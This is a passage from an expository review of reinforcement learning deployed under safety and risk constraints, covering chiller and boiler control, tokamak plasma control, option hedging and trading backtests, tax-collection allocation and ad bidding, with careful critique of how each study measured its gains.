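Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of either plant. They had almost a year of records from the old controller, but it followed fixed rules and often kept the same settings throughout. The neural networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's demand without using the settings. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing a setting.

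This is the same lack of support that limits learning from hospital records. The team solved it by discarding the old controller's data and training only on what BCOOLER had collected, although there was only about a tenth as much. They could collect data this way because running a pump at a slightly inefficient setting for five minutes does little harm.

The team also tested whether the networks had learned basic facts about the plant. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling demand of about 200 tons (one ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. The engineers compiled a few dozen such relationships from expert knowledge and past data, then scored each new model on whether its predictions changed in the right direction and by the right amount. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to install a new model. The engineers sometimes accepted larger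 ordinary prediction errors to get a model that responded correctly to the settings.

BCOOLER produced only about 300 new data points a day. The team retrained it daily and engineers repaired it as it ran, so the published savings don't show what a fixed policy would have achieved without intervention.

A power station that burns powdered coal must keep the pressure inside its boiler below that of the surrounding air, meet the demand for electricity, and limit pollution. Zhan and colleagues could not experiment on a live furnace, so they used one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors, reduced to 30 to 50 actions and 100 to 170 measurements of the state. They trained a neural network on this data to simulate the boiler, then trained the policy on a mixture of real and simulated data.

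They used two checks to reduce the harm from the simulator's mistakes. The first added small random changes to the input and discarded a simulated step if the predictions changed too much. The second estimated how common each combination of state and action was in the records, and reduced the reward for rare ones:

$$r' = \frac{r}{1 + \kappa\,\max(0,\; l-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated score for how common the combination is, $l$ is the threshold for calling it rare, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa$ at 5, a score 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward. The controller can still learn to choose an unusual action, but only if the action's predicted reward is still high enough after the reduction.

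A Lagrange multiplier also enforced a cap on the policy's expected safety violations, computed as a weighted sum across the limits on pressure, temperature, load and other quantities. A policy could stay under the cap while breaking one limit quite often if it rarely broke most of the others. Zhan and colleagues say that operation was safe at all four stations, but they publish no violation counts for individual limits. The operator who approved each change was the only protection they describe that could stop a bad recommendation from reaching the boiler.

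### How the savings were measured

Comparing a new controller's energy use with the previous month's can show a saving where there is none. Suppose a plant uses 800 kilowatts in hot hours and 200 in cool ones, whichever controller runs it. The old controller runs for 60 hot hours and 40 cool ones, and the new controller for 40 hot hours and 60 cool ones. Average use falls from 560 to 440 kilowatts, an apparent saving of 21%, only because the new controller ran for fewer hot hours.

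To reduce this problem, Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily, so each ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. They left out the first two hours after each change, when the previous controller's actions could still affect the result. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences.

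Rawat lists the savings as 9% at a university's chiller plant and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Engineers had tuned the old controller while preparing the sites for the test, which made it a fair baseline. The savings over a neglected cooling plant might therefore be larger.

The averaging method could still make the savings look larger than they were. Luo and colleagues weighted each group by the time the plant spent in those conditions. If the differences they averaged were percentages, an hour of low energy use counted as much as an hour of high use. Suppose a policy saves 15% in cool hours, when the plant normally draws 200 kilowatts, and 5% in an equal number of hot hours, when it normally draws 800. The average saving is 10%, but the plant's total energy use falls by only 7%. BCOOLER did save a larger share in cooler weather and at lower demand, so averaging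 percentages could have overstated its total savings in the same way.

The season also affects how much the policy can save, because the equipment runs close to its maximum when demand is high, which leaves the policy few choices. One of the tests ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August, so a site with long, hot summers might save less than these results suggest. The savings grew during the test, but the researchers can't say how much of that growth came from better learning, software repairs or cooler autumn weather. They give no margin of error for either figure.

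Rawat counts these tests as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, but they are unusually large for this subject. The earlier real-building tests that Luo and colleagues list covered a single room, one floor of an office building, and the hot water systems of 20 houses. The company had earlier announced automatic cooling of Google's data centres, and Luo and colleagues say BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar. Rawat doesn't count the data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

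The boiler tests had a much weaker comparison. Operators followed DeepThermal's advice for one to two hours, and the researchers compared the boiler's efficiency with its value at the start. The largest increase in each of six tests at two stations was between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, which reduces the fuel needed for the same heat by about 0.7%.

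Choosing the largest increase in each test exaggerates the benefit. If a boiler's efficiency naturally varies during an hour, its highest reading will usually be above its first, even if nobody changes anything. Other measurements do suggest that combustion improved. In one test, unburned carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%, and in another the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C. But the operators may have paid closer attention than usual during a demonstration. A fairer test would alternate periods with and without the advice at the same electricity output and with the same coal.

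Zhan and colleagues estimate that a 0.5% improvement in a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. This estimate assumes the improvement lasts all year, but the longest test with exact times ran for just over two hours.

The chemical plant test was long, but few of its measurements have been published. Yokogawa's 40% reduction applies only to the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant. The announcement doesn't specify which months of manual control served as the baseline, or whether anyone adjusted for weather, output or available waste heat. Any of these could change how much steam the column needed.

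The length of the test is still useful evidence. The policy ran through winter and summer, as outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant. In March 2023 the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, agreed to formally adopt the policy. A company would be unlikely to do that if the policy regularly spoiled its products, but the decision doesn't show how large the saving was.

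### Controlling a plasma too fast for people

A plasma can drift into the wall of a tokamak too quickly for an operator to respond. In one of the TCV experiments, the instability had a growth rate of 1.4 kilohertz, so a small vertical drift would grow almost threefold in 0.7 milliseconds. The learned policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, or about seven times in that interval. It had to compute each set of voltages within 50 microseconds.

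Degrave and colleagues trained the policy in a physics simulator. They varied the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and distribution of current, and added delays and noise to the sensors. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once.

The policy learned its limits through penalties. If the current in a coil became too high, for example, the simulated run ended and the policy received a large negative reward. The team did the same for conditions the simulator was known to represent badly, which discouraged the policy from relying on behaviour that might exist only in the simulator. In some experiments they also penalised coil currents near zero, because the real power supplies could get stuck there.

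These penalties work only during training, so blocking a dangerous command on the real machine would take a separate check, such as a shield.

In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and held it in place before the learned policy took over. In the first test, this handover came after 87 milliseconds. Engineers also checked in advance that every policy could compute its actions in time.

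In that test, the policy raised and lowered the plasma's current, stretched the plasma, moved it and prepared it for shutdown. The typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 centimetres in shape, well within the goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. The shape error was close to the limit of what the researchers could measure, because their method for reconstructing the plasma's edge was accurate to about a centimetre.

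Degrave and colleagues also produced several harder shapes, including two separate plasmas that the learned policy held in the machine for 200 milliseconds. They think conventional methods could probably do this too, but only after much more design work. They report how closely each plasma followed its targets, but they don't compare the policy with a conventional controller on the same task, so the results don't show that it is more accurate or safer. They also don't report a failure rate over repeated attempts.

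### Avoiding a disruption at DIII-D

A tearing instability breaks up the magnetic structure that confines the plasma. It can cause a disruption, in which the plasma is suddenly lost. Even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the much larger tokamak that an international partnership is building.

Seo and colleagues used past DIII-D experiments to train a neural network that estimates the chance of a tearing instability 25 milliseconds ahead. They then used this network as a simulator to train a policy that controls the total power of the heating beams and one aspect of the plasma's shape. The machine's existing control system converts the policy's choices into commands for individual beams and coils.

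The reward depends on the plasma's pressure, $\beta_N$, and the estimated chance of instability, $T$:

$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & T < k \\ k - T & T \ge k \end{cases}$$

High pressure is good for fusion, but it tends to make the plasma less stable. With a threshold $k$ of 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, the reward is 2.3 if the estimated chance of instability is 0.4, and −0.1 if it is 0.6. Crossing the threshold lowers the reward far more than a small rise in pressure could raise it, so the policy learns to put stability first.

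The researchers tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The plasma lasted to the planned end of the main phase at 0.5 and 0.7, but the most cautious policy, at 0.2, failed. It repeatedly reduced the beam power to a minimum that the operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-performance state. At 5.5 seconds a large instability appeared. The network had predicted the instability about 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but the minimum prevented the policy from cutting the power further.

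The policy was trained without that minimum, so it learned to rely on an action that was sometimes unavailable. When the minimum, an ordinary protection against a different problem, blocked that action, the policy couldn't respond adequately. Training with the minimum in place might have taught it to change the plasma's shape earlier, or to avoid running so close to the minimum. One failed run isn't enough to tell whether either would have worked, but engineers can avoid this mistake by including every limit of the real control system in the simulator.

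A second run under the learned policy also ended in a disruption, after the machine lost control of the plasma's current. Seo and colleagues say the policy did not directly cause this. They identify both failed runs by number, which gives readers more evidence about safety than a general statement that operation was safe.

The comparison across the whole session is less convincing. All but one of the runs before the first run under the policy ended in a disruption, and only two did afterwards. But the first group includes runs in which an instability began before the policy could take over. A drug trial would have the same problem if it counted patients who died before their first dose as untreated. A fairer comparison would include only runs that were still stable at the planned handover time, with or without the learned policy.

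Seo and colleagues also report that the policy lowered the estimated chance of instability in 98.6% of unstable cases in a sample of 1,000 past plasma states. Those estimates come from the same network used to train the policy, so any mistake in the network would affect both the policy and the estimates. The runs that lasted to the end are stronger evidence, although there were few of them.

More recent work has tried learned control on other tasks and machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy trained in a simulator and connected to DIII-D's existing control system. The policy works directly from magnetic measurements, without first calculating the shape of the plasma. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a 2026 demonstration of this approach on DIII-D and a study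 of shape control under large disturbances on EAST, a Chinese tokamak. It also cites work for another Chinese machine, EXL-50U, that used a simulator calibrated with experimental data.

In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) studied how to shut a plasma down safely. In a predict-first experiment, researchers commit to a prediction before they run the machine. This is a harder test of a learned model than computing its predictions afterwards, because researchers cannot adjust the model to fit a result they have not seen.

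## Limiting rare large losses in hedging and trading

Researchers can't stage a market crash to test whether a learned policy limits rare financial losses, so they have to use simulated prices or the few crashes on record. Much of this work concerns hedging, which means trading one asset to offset losses on another.

### How a bank hedges an option

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share on a set date at a fixed price, called the strike. Suppose a bank sells a one-year call with a strike of 100 for a premium of 8, when the share costs 100. If the share ends the year at 130, the bank owes the buyer 30 and loses 22 after counting the premium. If the share ends below 100, the bank owes nothing and keeps the 8.

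The bank buys some of the shares to protect itself. The usual method, delta hedging, uses the Black-Scholes model to calculate delta, which is how much the option's value changes when the share price changes by 1. If the share's volatility is 20% a year and interest is zero, delta is 0.54, so the bank holds 0.54 of a share for each option it has sold. If the share price rises slightly, the gain on the shares cancels the loss on the option.

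The delta changes as the price moves. If the share soon rises to 110, the delta becomes about 0.72 and the bank has to buy another 0.18 of a share. If the price then falls back to 100, the bank sells that 0.18 for less than it paid. The premium exactly covers these small losses in the Black-Scholes model, which assumes that trading is continuous and free, but a real bank trades at intervals and pays for every trade.

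The bank also faces sudden jumps in the share price. If the share goes from 100 to 120 overnight, the bank's 0.54 of a share gains 10.80, but the option's value rises by about 14.20, so the bank loses 3.40 despite following the model's hedge exactly.

### Hedging as a learning problem

Each trading day, a hedging program chooses how many shares to hold. The state can include the share price, the time left on the option, the shares already held and the profit or loss so far. A common reward is the day's change in the value of the whole position:

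$$r_t = h_t(S_{t+1}-S_t) + (V_{t+1}-V_t) - k\,|h_t-h_{t-1}|\,S_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the number of shares held, $S_t$ is the share price, $V_t$ is the value of the options to the bank (negative if it has sold them), and $k$ is the cost of trading as a fraction of the amount traded. For the overnight jump, the first term is 10.80 and the second is −14.20. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the total profit or loss.

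A program that maximised the average of this total would have little reason to hedge, because hedging mainly reduces risk and costs money. Hans Buehler and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a method called deep hedging, which scores the final profit or loss with a measure of risk. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, describe how it works:

1. Simulate many possible price paths.
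2. Let a neural network choose the trades along each path.
3. Add up the profit or loss on each path, after trading costs.
4. Score the whole set of results with the chosen risk measure.
5. Adjust the network to improve the score, then repeat.

Deep hedging normally uses a convex risk measure, which has to meet three conditions. A position that does at least as well as another in every case can't count as riskier. A mix of two positions can't be riskier than the weighted average of their separate risks. Adding cash must reduce the measured risk by exactly the amount added. CVaR, the average loss in the worst outcomes, satisfies all three. The third condition also helps the bank set a price. If the best hedge loses 12 on average in the worst 5% of cases, before counting the premium, a premium of 12 brings the measured risk to zero.

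Because the score depends only on the final result, the program gets no separate feedback on each trade. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, cite a comparison by Neagu and colleagues in which only adjusting the policy directly gave satisfactory hedges under this kind of score. They note that this approach is arguably closer to ordinary supervised learning than to reinforcement learning. It also needs a simulator that lets the program calculate how a small change in each trade would affect the final result.

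### Learning the outcomes before choosing the risk measure

A policy trained for one risk measure may be wrong for another, and a bank often uses several. Regulators ask for the average loss at prescribed levels, while a bank's internal limits may combine different parts of the tail of the loss distribution. Ordinary deep hedging requires a new training run for each risk measure.

Cherrat and colleagues instead learn the whole distribution of profit and loss as a set of quantiles, then apply the risk measure as weights on those quantiles:

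$$J_w(\pi) = \int_0^1 w(\tau)\,Z^\pi_\tau\,d\tau$$

Here $Z^\pi_\tau$ is the result at quantile $\tau$ under policy $\pi$, and $w(\tau)$ is its weight. Suppose a hedge has four equally likely results: −8, −2, 1 and 3. Equal weights give the mean, −1.5. Splitting the weight equally between the lowest two gives −5, the average of the worst half, and putting it all on the lowest gives −8. The bank can change the weights without relearning the four results.

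New weights can also change which hedge is best, so scoring an existing policy isn't enough. Cherrat and colleagues therefore also use the learned distribution to plan new trades. In their numerical experiments, direct policy search came within 2% of reference solutions they computed by dynamic programming, and they could use a single learned distribution to plan for risk measures chosen later. These experiments tested the calculation in known models, so they don't show how well the learned distribution would match a real market.

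### Why tomorrow's calculation can reverse today's plan

If a bank chooses a plan by minimising the CVaR of its final loss, the same calculation can favour abandoning that plan the next day.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the bank loses 50 on the first day, and otherwise it loses nothing at all. After a bad first day, it can close the position at a further cost of 12, or keep it and accept a 10% chance of losing another 100. On the first morning, the bank compares the two plans by their average loss in the worst 5% of cases:

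| Plan after a bad first day | Worst 5%, seen from the first morning | Worst 5%, seen after the bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Close the position | 62 | 62 |
| Keep the position | 60 | 150 |

On the first morning, keeping the position looks better than closing it. The worst 5% of cases are exactly those with a bad first day, so the calculation averages all the outcomes that could follow one, with a 90% chance of losing 50 in total and a 10% chance of losing 150. After a bad first day, the worst 5% includes only the worst of the remaining outcomes. The loss is 150 in all of them, so closing the position looks far better.

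The original plan achieves the lower CVaR only if the bank carries it out. A program can follow the plan by keeping its original threshold in the state, as described earlier for CVaR over a series of decisions. But a risk manager who recalculates every evening would overrule the program just after a large loss.

One solution is to measure risk again at each date, working backwards from the end. The bank first works out that after a bad day it would close the position for a total loss of 62, then uses that figure to choose what to do on the first morning. This keeps its plans consistent, but the bank is no longer minimising the CVaR of the final loss. The score also becomes more pessimistic with each additional date. In the example, the plan to keep the position gets a score of 150, a loss that happens in only 0.5% of cases, even though the bank set out to look at the worst 5%.

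The entropic risk measure avoids the conflict. It converts an uncertain profit $X$ into a certain amount that the bank would accept instead:

$$U_\lambda(X) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda X}\right]$$

A larger $\lambda$ means more aversion to risk. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, keeping the position is as bad as losing a further 15.9 for certain, so the bank would close it for 12. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the equivalent loss is only 10.5, so the bank would keep it. With either value, the bank makes the same choice on both days. Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* that applying this measure at each date and then combining the results gives the same answer as applying it once to the total.

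But the exponential can make training unstable. A common training formula gives almost no weight to errors when the estimated value is very high, and its errors grow enormously when the value is very low. Udovichenko and colleagues tested a formula that depends only on the size and direction of the prediction error. It did better than the alternatives in their experiments, which included hedging and portfolio problems with simulated prices and known solutions. Another drawback of the entropic measure for a bank is that doubling a position doesn't simply double the measured risk.

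Banks also have reason to look at individual dates because the timing of losses affects their budgets and financing. Cacciamani and colleagues at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo discuss an earlier measure that penalises differences between each period's profit and the overall average. It worked well for hedging but can distort the sale of a large holding. Suppose the best way to sell loses 5 on the first day, 3 on the second and 1 on the third. The earlier measure gives this plan a penalty of 8, the sum of the squared differences from the average loss of 3, even though the losses are certain. Cacciamani and colleagues set a separate target for each date, which reduces the penalty to zero. They have tested the idea only on small example problems.

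### An options market maker tested on real prices

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a hedging policy on real prices and compared it with delta hedging in a later period. A market maker buys and sells options whenever clients want to trade, so it often holds a mix of options it did not choose.

The training data were S&P 500 index and option prices from 1996 to 2017, including the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis. Each training run replayed 40 consecutive trading days. The market maker began with three options. Simulated clients then added calls and puts at random, arriving twice as often on days with large price moves. Trading the index cost 0.03% of the amount traded.

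The policy's only inputs were the index price and the combined delta of the options. Each day it set the hedge at between −0.2 and 2 times the ordinary delta hedge. It learned 99 quantiles of the remaining profit or loss and favoured hedges that improved the worst 5% of outcomes. Two networks estimated each quantile, and the program used the lower estimate to guard against underestimating rare losses.

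Chen and colleagues trained the policy five times and tested it on 40-day windows between January 2018 and August 2023. These were the average results in the worst 5% of windows, in the study's own units:

| Market during the window | Delta hedging | Learned policy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | −201.9 | −184.0 | 8.9% smaller |
| Volatile and rising | −122.5 | −134.6 | 9.9% larger |
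| Calm and falling | −67.6 | −64.6 | 4.4% smaller |
| Calm and rising | −50.9 | −54.7 | 7.4% larger |
| All windows | −80.2 | −77.7 | 3.1% smaller |

The policy reduced losses when the market fell but increased them when the market rose. Its average result was 0.65 lower per window than with delta hedging, and the standard deviation was unchanged.

When the client options would lose money from a rise in the index, the policy did this by buying less of the index than a full hedge required, especially after prices had fallen. The combined position then gained from further falls. This works like insurance, but it is also a bet on the index's direction, and a bank that requires its traders to avoid such bets might not allow it.

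Chen and colleagues tested six simpler rules, choosing their settings on the training data. The best rule, which kept the hedge within a band around 95% of the delta, improved the tail result by 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the learned policy. It also raised the average result by 0.41. A bank would have to decide whether the learned policy's extra 1.2 points of protection in the worst windows are worth giving up about 1.06 in the average window.

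The choice of risk measure also affected the results. A version trained to improve only the 5% quantile, rather than the average of the results below it, still improved that average by 1.9 points without lowering the overall average.

The source of the training data clearly affected the results of this test. The same program trained on a standard price simulator with constant volatility had a tail loss 1.0% larger than delta hedging. Setting that simulator to the test period's actual volatility, which nobody could have known in advance, only brought the program level with delta hedging. Training on a simulator with changing volatility reduced the tail loss by 1.1% relative to delta hedging. Real index prices combined with Black-Scholes option values reduced it by 1.9%, and real prices for both reduced it by 3.3% in the matching three training runs. The constant-volatility simulator contains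 no prolonged crises, so training on it did little to teach the program to protect against them.

The main weakness is that all the test windows come from one history. There were 1,386 starting dates, but windows that start a day apart share 39 of their 40 days. The whole period has room for only about 35 non-overlapping windows, and the worst 5% of 35 is fewer than two. When Chen and colleagues resampled the starting dates, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 1.1 to 3.8 points. When they resampled blocks of 63 trading days, which preserves more of the overlap, it was −2.1 to 8.1 points. The second interval is more believable, and it includes zero.

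The separate figures for volatile markets are even weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues counted only the most volatile tenth of windows as volatile, so the figures depend heavily on a few episodes such as the crash of March 2020.

### Two options on Chinese share indices

In a smaller study, *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) hedged one call option on the CSI 300 index and one on the SSE 50, both made up of large Chinese companies. The program adjusted its holding once a month. Each option was tested on a single price path, from June 2023 to June 2024, so the results can establish little.

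| Method | Loss on the CSI 300 option | Loss on the SSE 50 option |
|---|---|---|
| Delta hedging | 454.86 | 253.25 |
| Learned policy with CVaR | 401.23 | 189.86 |
| Learned policy, risk-neutral | 95.62 | 98.95 |

The program applies CVaR, unusually, to average losses. It estimates the average loss under many plausible values for the index's growth and volatility, then focuses on the worst of those averages. This protects against a mistaken price model, but it doesn't target the rare large losses that can happen even when the model is right. The table therefore can't show whether targeting those losses works.

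The risk-neutral policy's smaller losses are even less informative. The study's loss formula includes no trading cost, and the gain or loss on the hedge is proportional to the amount held. A policy that minimizes only the average loss should therefore hold as much of the index as allowed when it predicts a rise and none when it predicts a fall, regardless of the option it has sold. The risk-neutral policy was betting on the direction of the market, and over this year the bet produced smaller losses than hedging.

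Han and colleagues' test is too small to support their conclusion that their approach is cost-effective and robust for hedging in the real market. It covered two options on related indices over nearly the same year, with about 12 decisions each. An option seller who never hedges can also do very well for a year and then lose heavily when the market rises sharply. To measure protection against a loss that happens in 5% of years, researchers would need data from many separate years or a simulator they had good reason to trust.

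### Trading Bitcoin with a small position

Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, applied CVaR afresh at each date to Bitcoin trading. Each day, the program used recent returns and an index of market sentiment to choose one of six positions, ranging from a full bet on a fall in price to a full bet on a rise. They trained it on the first 70% of their data, which began in February 2018, and tested it on the last 918 days, ending in June 2026.

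| Strategy | Total return | Annual volatility | Largest fall from a peak | Average daily loss in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 23.6% | 9.57% | 6.5% | 0.41% |
| Always hold 20% in Bitcoin | 11.3% | 9.59% | 12.6% | 0.42% |
| Always hold 100% in Bitcoin | 35.4% | 47.93% | 52.2% | 2.10% |

On this evidence, a small position explains nearly all of the learned policy's large reduction in daily risk compared with holding only Bitcoin. A fixed 20% holding had almost the same volatility and tail loss as the learned policy. The policy probably switched between betting 20% on a rise and 20% on a fall, which would explain why its volatility was so close to that of the fixed holding and barely changed across 20 training runs.

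Wu and colleagues also defined the "tail" unusually widely, averaging results over the worst 40% of days, which includes many ordinary ones. A policy could score well on this measure and still be vulnerable to a single disastrous day.

The policy earned more than the fixed holding, and its value fell less from its peak. Repeating the training 20 times shows that this result doesn't depend on a lucky training run. But all 20 versions traded through the same 918 days, so the policy may still have been lucky in the market.

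### How a backtest misleads

The most familiar danger is choosing which strategy to report after seeing the test results. Suppose a researcher tests 20 strategies that are no better than the market on average, and each one's annual return differs from the market's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will beat the market by about 19 points on average, purely by chance.

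Gelissen and Yuan tested a portfolio policy on US and Chinese shares and gold. Each month's reward included a penalty based on the average loss in the worst 5% of simulated outcomes. Over 22 months, the main version returned 71.6%, compared with 49.2% for an equal split among the seven assets. They also tested several other versions over the same period, so the main version's return is a fair estimate only if they chose that version beforehand.

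The ranking of the versions was also uncertain. The main version, trained on both simulated and historical data, had a risk-adjusted annual return of 33.1%, compared with 32.2% for a version trained on historical data alone. These figures leave out two of the original 24 periods because the US and Chinese markets shared too few trading days in them. With all 24 included, the main version was slightly behind, at 30.4% compared with 30.5%. After adjusting for multiple comparisons, Gelissen and Yuan found no statistically significant advantage for the main version over any of the three alternative training methods.

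A backtest can also miss the large losses that the policy is supposed to limit. In those 22 months, the equal split never fell more than 5.2% from its peak, so the CVaR penalty had little to prevent. If a crisis occurs once every 20 years on average, a test as long as the one by Chen and colleagues has about a 75% chance of missing it. In most tests of that length, a policy that sells insurance against such a crisis would collect premiums throughout and look almost free of risk.

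Small errors in trading costs matter most for strategies that trade often. Wu and colleagues trained the Bitcoin program without these costs but charged 0.05% of each trade in the test. At the reported rate of trading, this came to about 8% of the money invested over the whole period. If the true cost were about 0.12%, the program's advantage over the fixed 20% holding would disappear. The test also left out the cost of borrowing Bitcoin to bet on a fall in its price. Chen and colleagues handled costs better by recalculating their results at rates from zero to 0.2%, and the improvement in tail loss remained between 1.9 and 4.6 points.

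The way researchers count trades can also hide costs. Gelissen and Yuan's main comparison charges for a trade only when an asset's target share changes. The equal split therefore appears never to trade, although it would have to sell assets that had risen and buy ones that had fallen every month to stay equal.

A backtest also leaves out the effect of large orders on prices. Suppose a fund sells a million shares in ten equal blocks, starting at a price of 100, and each block lowers the price of the next by 0.1. A backtest using the original price would record 100 million in proceeds, but the fund would receive 450,000 less. Cherrat and colleagues explicitly assume that the hedger's trades do not affect prices. That assumption is risky for a bank that has sold many call options, because hedging requires it to buy shares as the price rises and sell them as it falls, and these trades can push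 the price further in the same direction.

All of these hedging and trading results come from simulated or past prices. A live test with small amounts of money would give direct evidence about trading costs within weeks, and gradually increasing the order size would show how much the policy's trades move prices. Learning about rare losses would take far longer, because a crisis that comes once every 20 years has about a 95% chance of not occurring during a year of live trading.

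## Allocating money, effort and stock under constraints

Learned policies have reached everyday use in tax collection, advertising and stock control, partly because their results are known quickly. A tax office finds out within months whether a debtor has paid, and an online shop sees within days whether an item has sold, while an investment fund may wait twenty years to learn whether its policy survives a crash. The dangers in these three fields are overspending a budget, giving staff more work than they can do, breaking a legal rule and running out of stock.

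### Collecting overdue taxes in New York

New York State collects more than $1 billion a year in overdue taxes. Its tax department used to take nearly every debtor through the same steps: a phone call, then a warrant (a legal claim on the debtor's property), then a levy, which makes a bank or another third party hand over the debtor's money. State law requires a warrant before a levy.

In December 2009 the department began using a constrained policy to recommend the next step for each debtor. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2010) describe it in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a list of about 200 facts, such as past payments, the size of the debt and earlier warrants. The reward is the money collected. The actions include passing the case to another office, doing nothing, and these five:

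| Action | Staff hours | Daily maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Phone call | 0.14 | 2,000 |
| Warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Levy | 0.09 | 5,000 |
| Visit | 0.625 | 5,000 |

The call centre had 225 staff hours a day, enough for about 1,600 phone calls if staff did nothing else. About 300 legal and business rules removed forbidden actions for each debtor before the program chose one. One rule blocked a levy without a warrant, and another blocked letters to a debtor who had promised to pay within 30 days.

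The program sorts debtors into groups and decides how many times, $M(x,a)$, to take action $a$ in group $x$:

$$\max_M \sum_{x,a} R(x,a)\,M(x,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x,a} h(a)\,M(x,a) \le B, \qquad \sum_a M(x,a) = n_x$$

Here $R(x,a)$ is the estimated long-term value of the action, $h(a)$ is the staff time it takes, $B$ is the time available and $n_x$ is the number of debtors in the group. Each office has its own time limit.

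Suppose a phone call to a debtor brings in $70 on average and a levy brings in $54. A levy takes less staff time, so levies raise $600 per staff hour and calls raise $500. With nine staff hours left and plenty of debtors, the program chooses levies, because 100 levies would raise $5,400 and 64 calls would raise about $4,500.

### Learning the value of a warrant

Abe and colleagues trained the program on about a million records from a few hundred thousand taxpayers. They adapted the Q-learning formula used for sepsis treatment:

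$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi^*(s'))\,]$$

Ordinary Q-learning assumes the best action will be taken in the next state, even if the staff have no time for it. Here $\pi^*$ is the best allocation that the staff could carry out and the rules permit. A warrant often brings in no money until a levy follows, so another warrant is worth less if the office has no time for more levies. The deployed version also adjusts for the uneven time between actions on a case.

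For example, one group in the results included only debtors with at least one source of money that a later levy could reach. The program recommended warrants for 5,103 of them and no action for 152.

The method assumes that the mix of debtors stays roughly the same whatever the office does, which is plausible over a few weeks. Over several years, a policy that collects the easy debts well would leave a larger share of hard ones, and its old estimates would become too optimistic.

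Before relying on the policy, Abe and colleagues used importance weighting to estimate its value from old cases, and found a significant advantage over past practice. They gave each recorded action a single weight instead of multiplying weights over a whole case. This makes the estimate less variable, but it doesn't fully account for what would happen if the new policy also made all the later decisions.

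They also used records of charity mailings to test whether it helps to include the limits during learning. Including them gave a higher reward than imposing them only after learning, by about 4% of the old policy's reward. This gain was also estimated from records.

### How much of the extra $83 million came from the policy?

In *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012) report that collections rose by $83 million, or 8.22%, between 2009 and 2010. Most of them worked for the tax department or for IBM, which helped build the collections system. Because collections usually rose by 2% to 4% a year, the researchers credit the system with $40 million to $50 million of the increase. Their forecast of $120 million to $150 million over three years assumes the same gain each year.

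The usual range is a doubtful baseline because collections had already risen by 6% in 2009, before the system started. A new program that matched bank accounts to debtors contributed to that rise. If collections would have risen another 6% in 2010 without the system, the system would account for only about $22 million of that year's increase.

The comparison could also understate the gain. Miller and colleagues expected the benefit of the bank matching to fade, and the call centre was short of staff for much of 2010. The department had forecast growth of only 3%, almost all of it from the new system. But nobody can tell from two yearly totals how much these influences offset one another.

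The results for individual actions are more persuasive. The department issued 9% fewer warrants and served 3% fewer levies, yet revenue from both rose. Revenue per warrant increased by 22%, but if the 9% of warrants it dropped would have raised nothing, dropping them would by itself have lifted the average by about 10%.

A fairer test would have randomly assigned similar cases to the old rules or the new policy. The software could already run two models side by side until one was clearly better, so the old rules could have been one of them.

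### Bidding for advertisements without wasting the budget

Online advertisers buy space in auctions that take a few milliseconds, so software bids for them. In *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2022), Mou, Huo and colleagues trained a bidding policy at Alibaba. The state is the money left, the money spent and the time left. The policy sets the bid, and its reward is the total value of the advertising space it wins. Total spending must not exceed the advertiser's budget, and a training run ends when the money runs out.

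A hard budget limit can't stop a policy from spending the money badly. Mou and colleagues therefore added a second limit for live experiments, in which the expected value won could fall by at most 5% compared with the policy already in use. They kept each experimental bid within a distance $\xi$ of the usual bid, for only part of the day. Leaving out discounting, the rule is:

$$\xi \le \frac{\epsilon}{L\,\Delta T}$$

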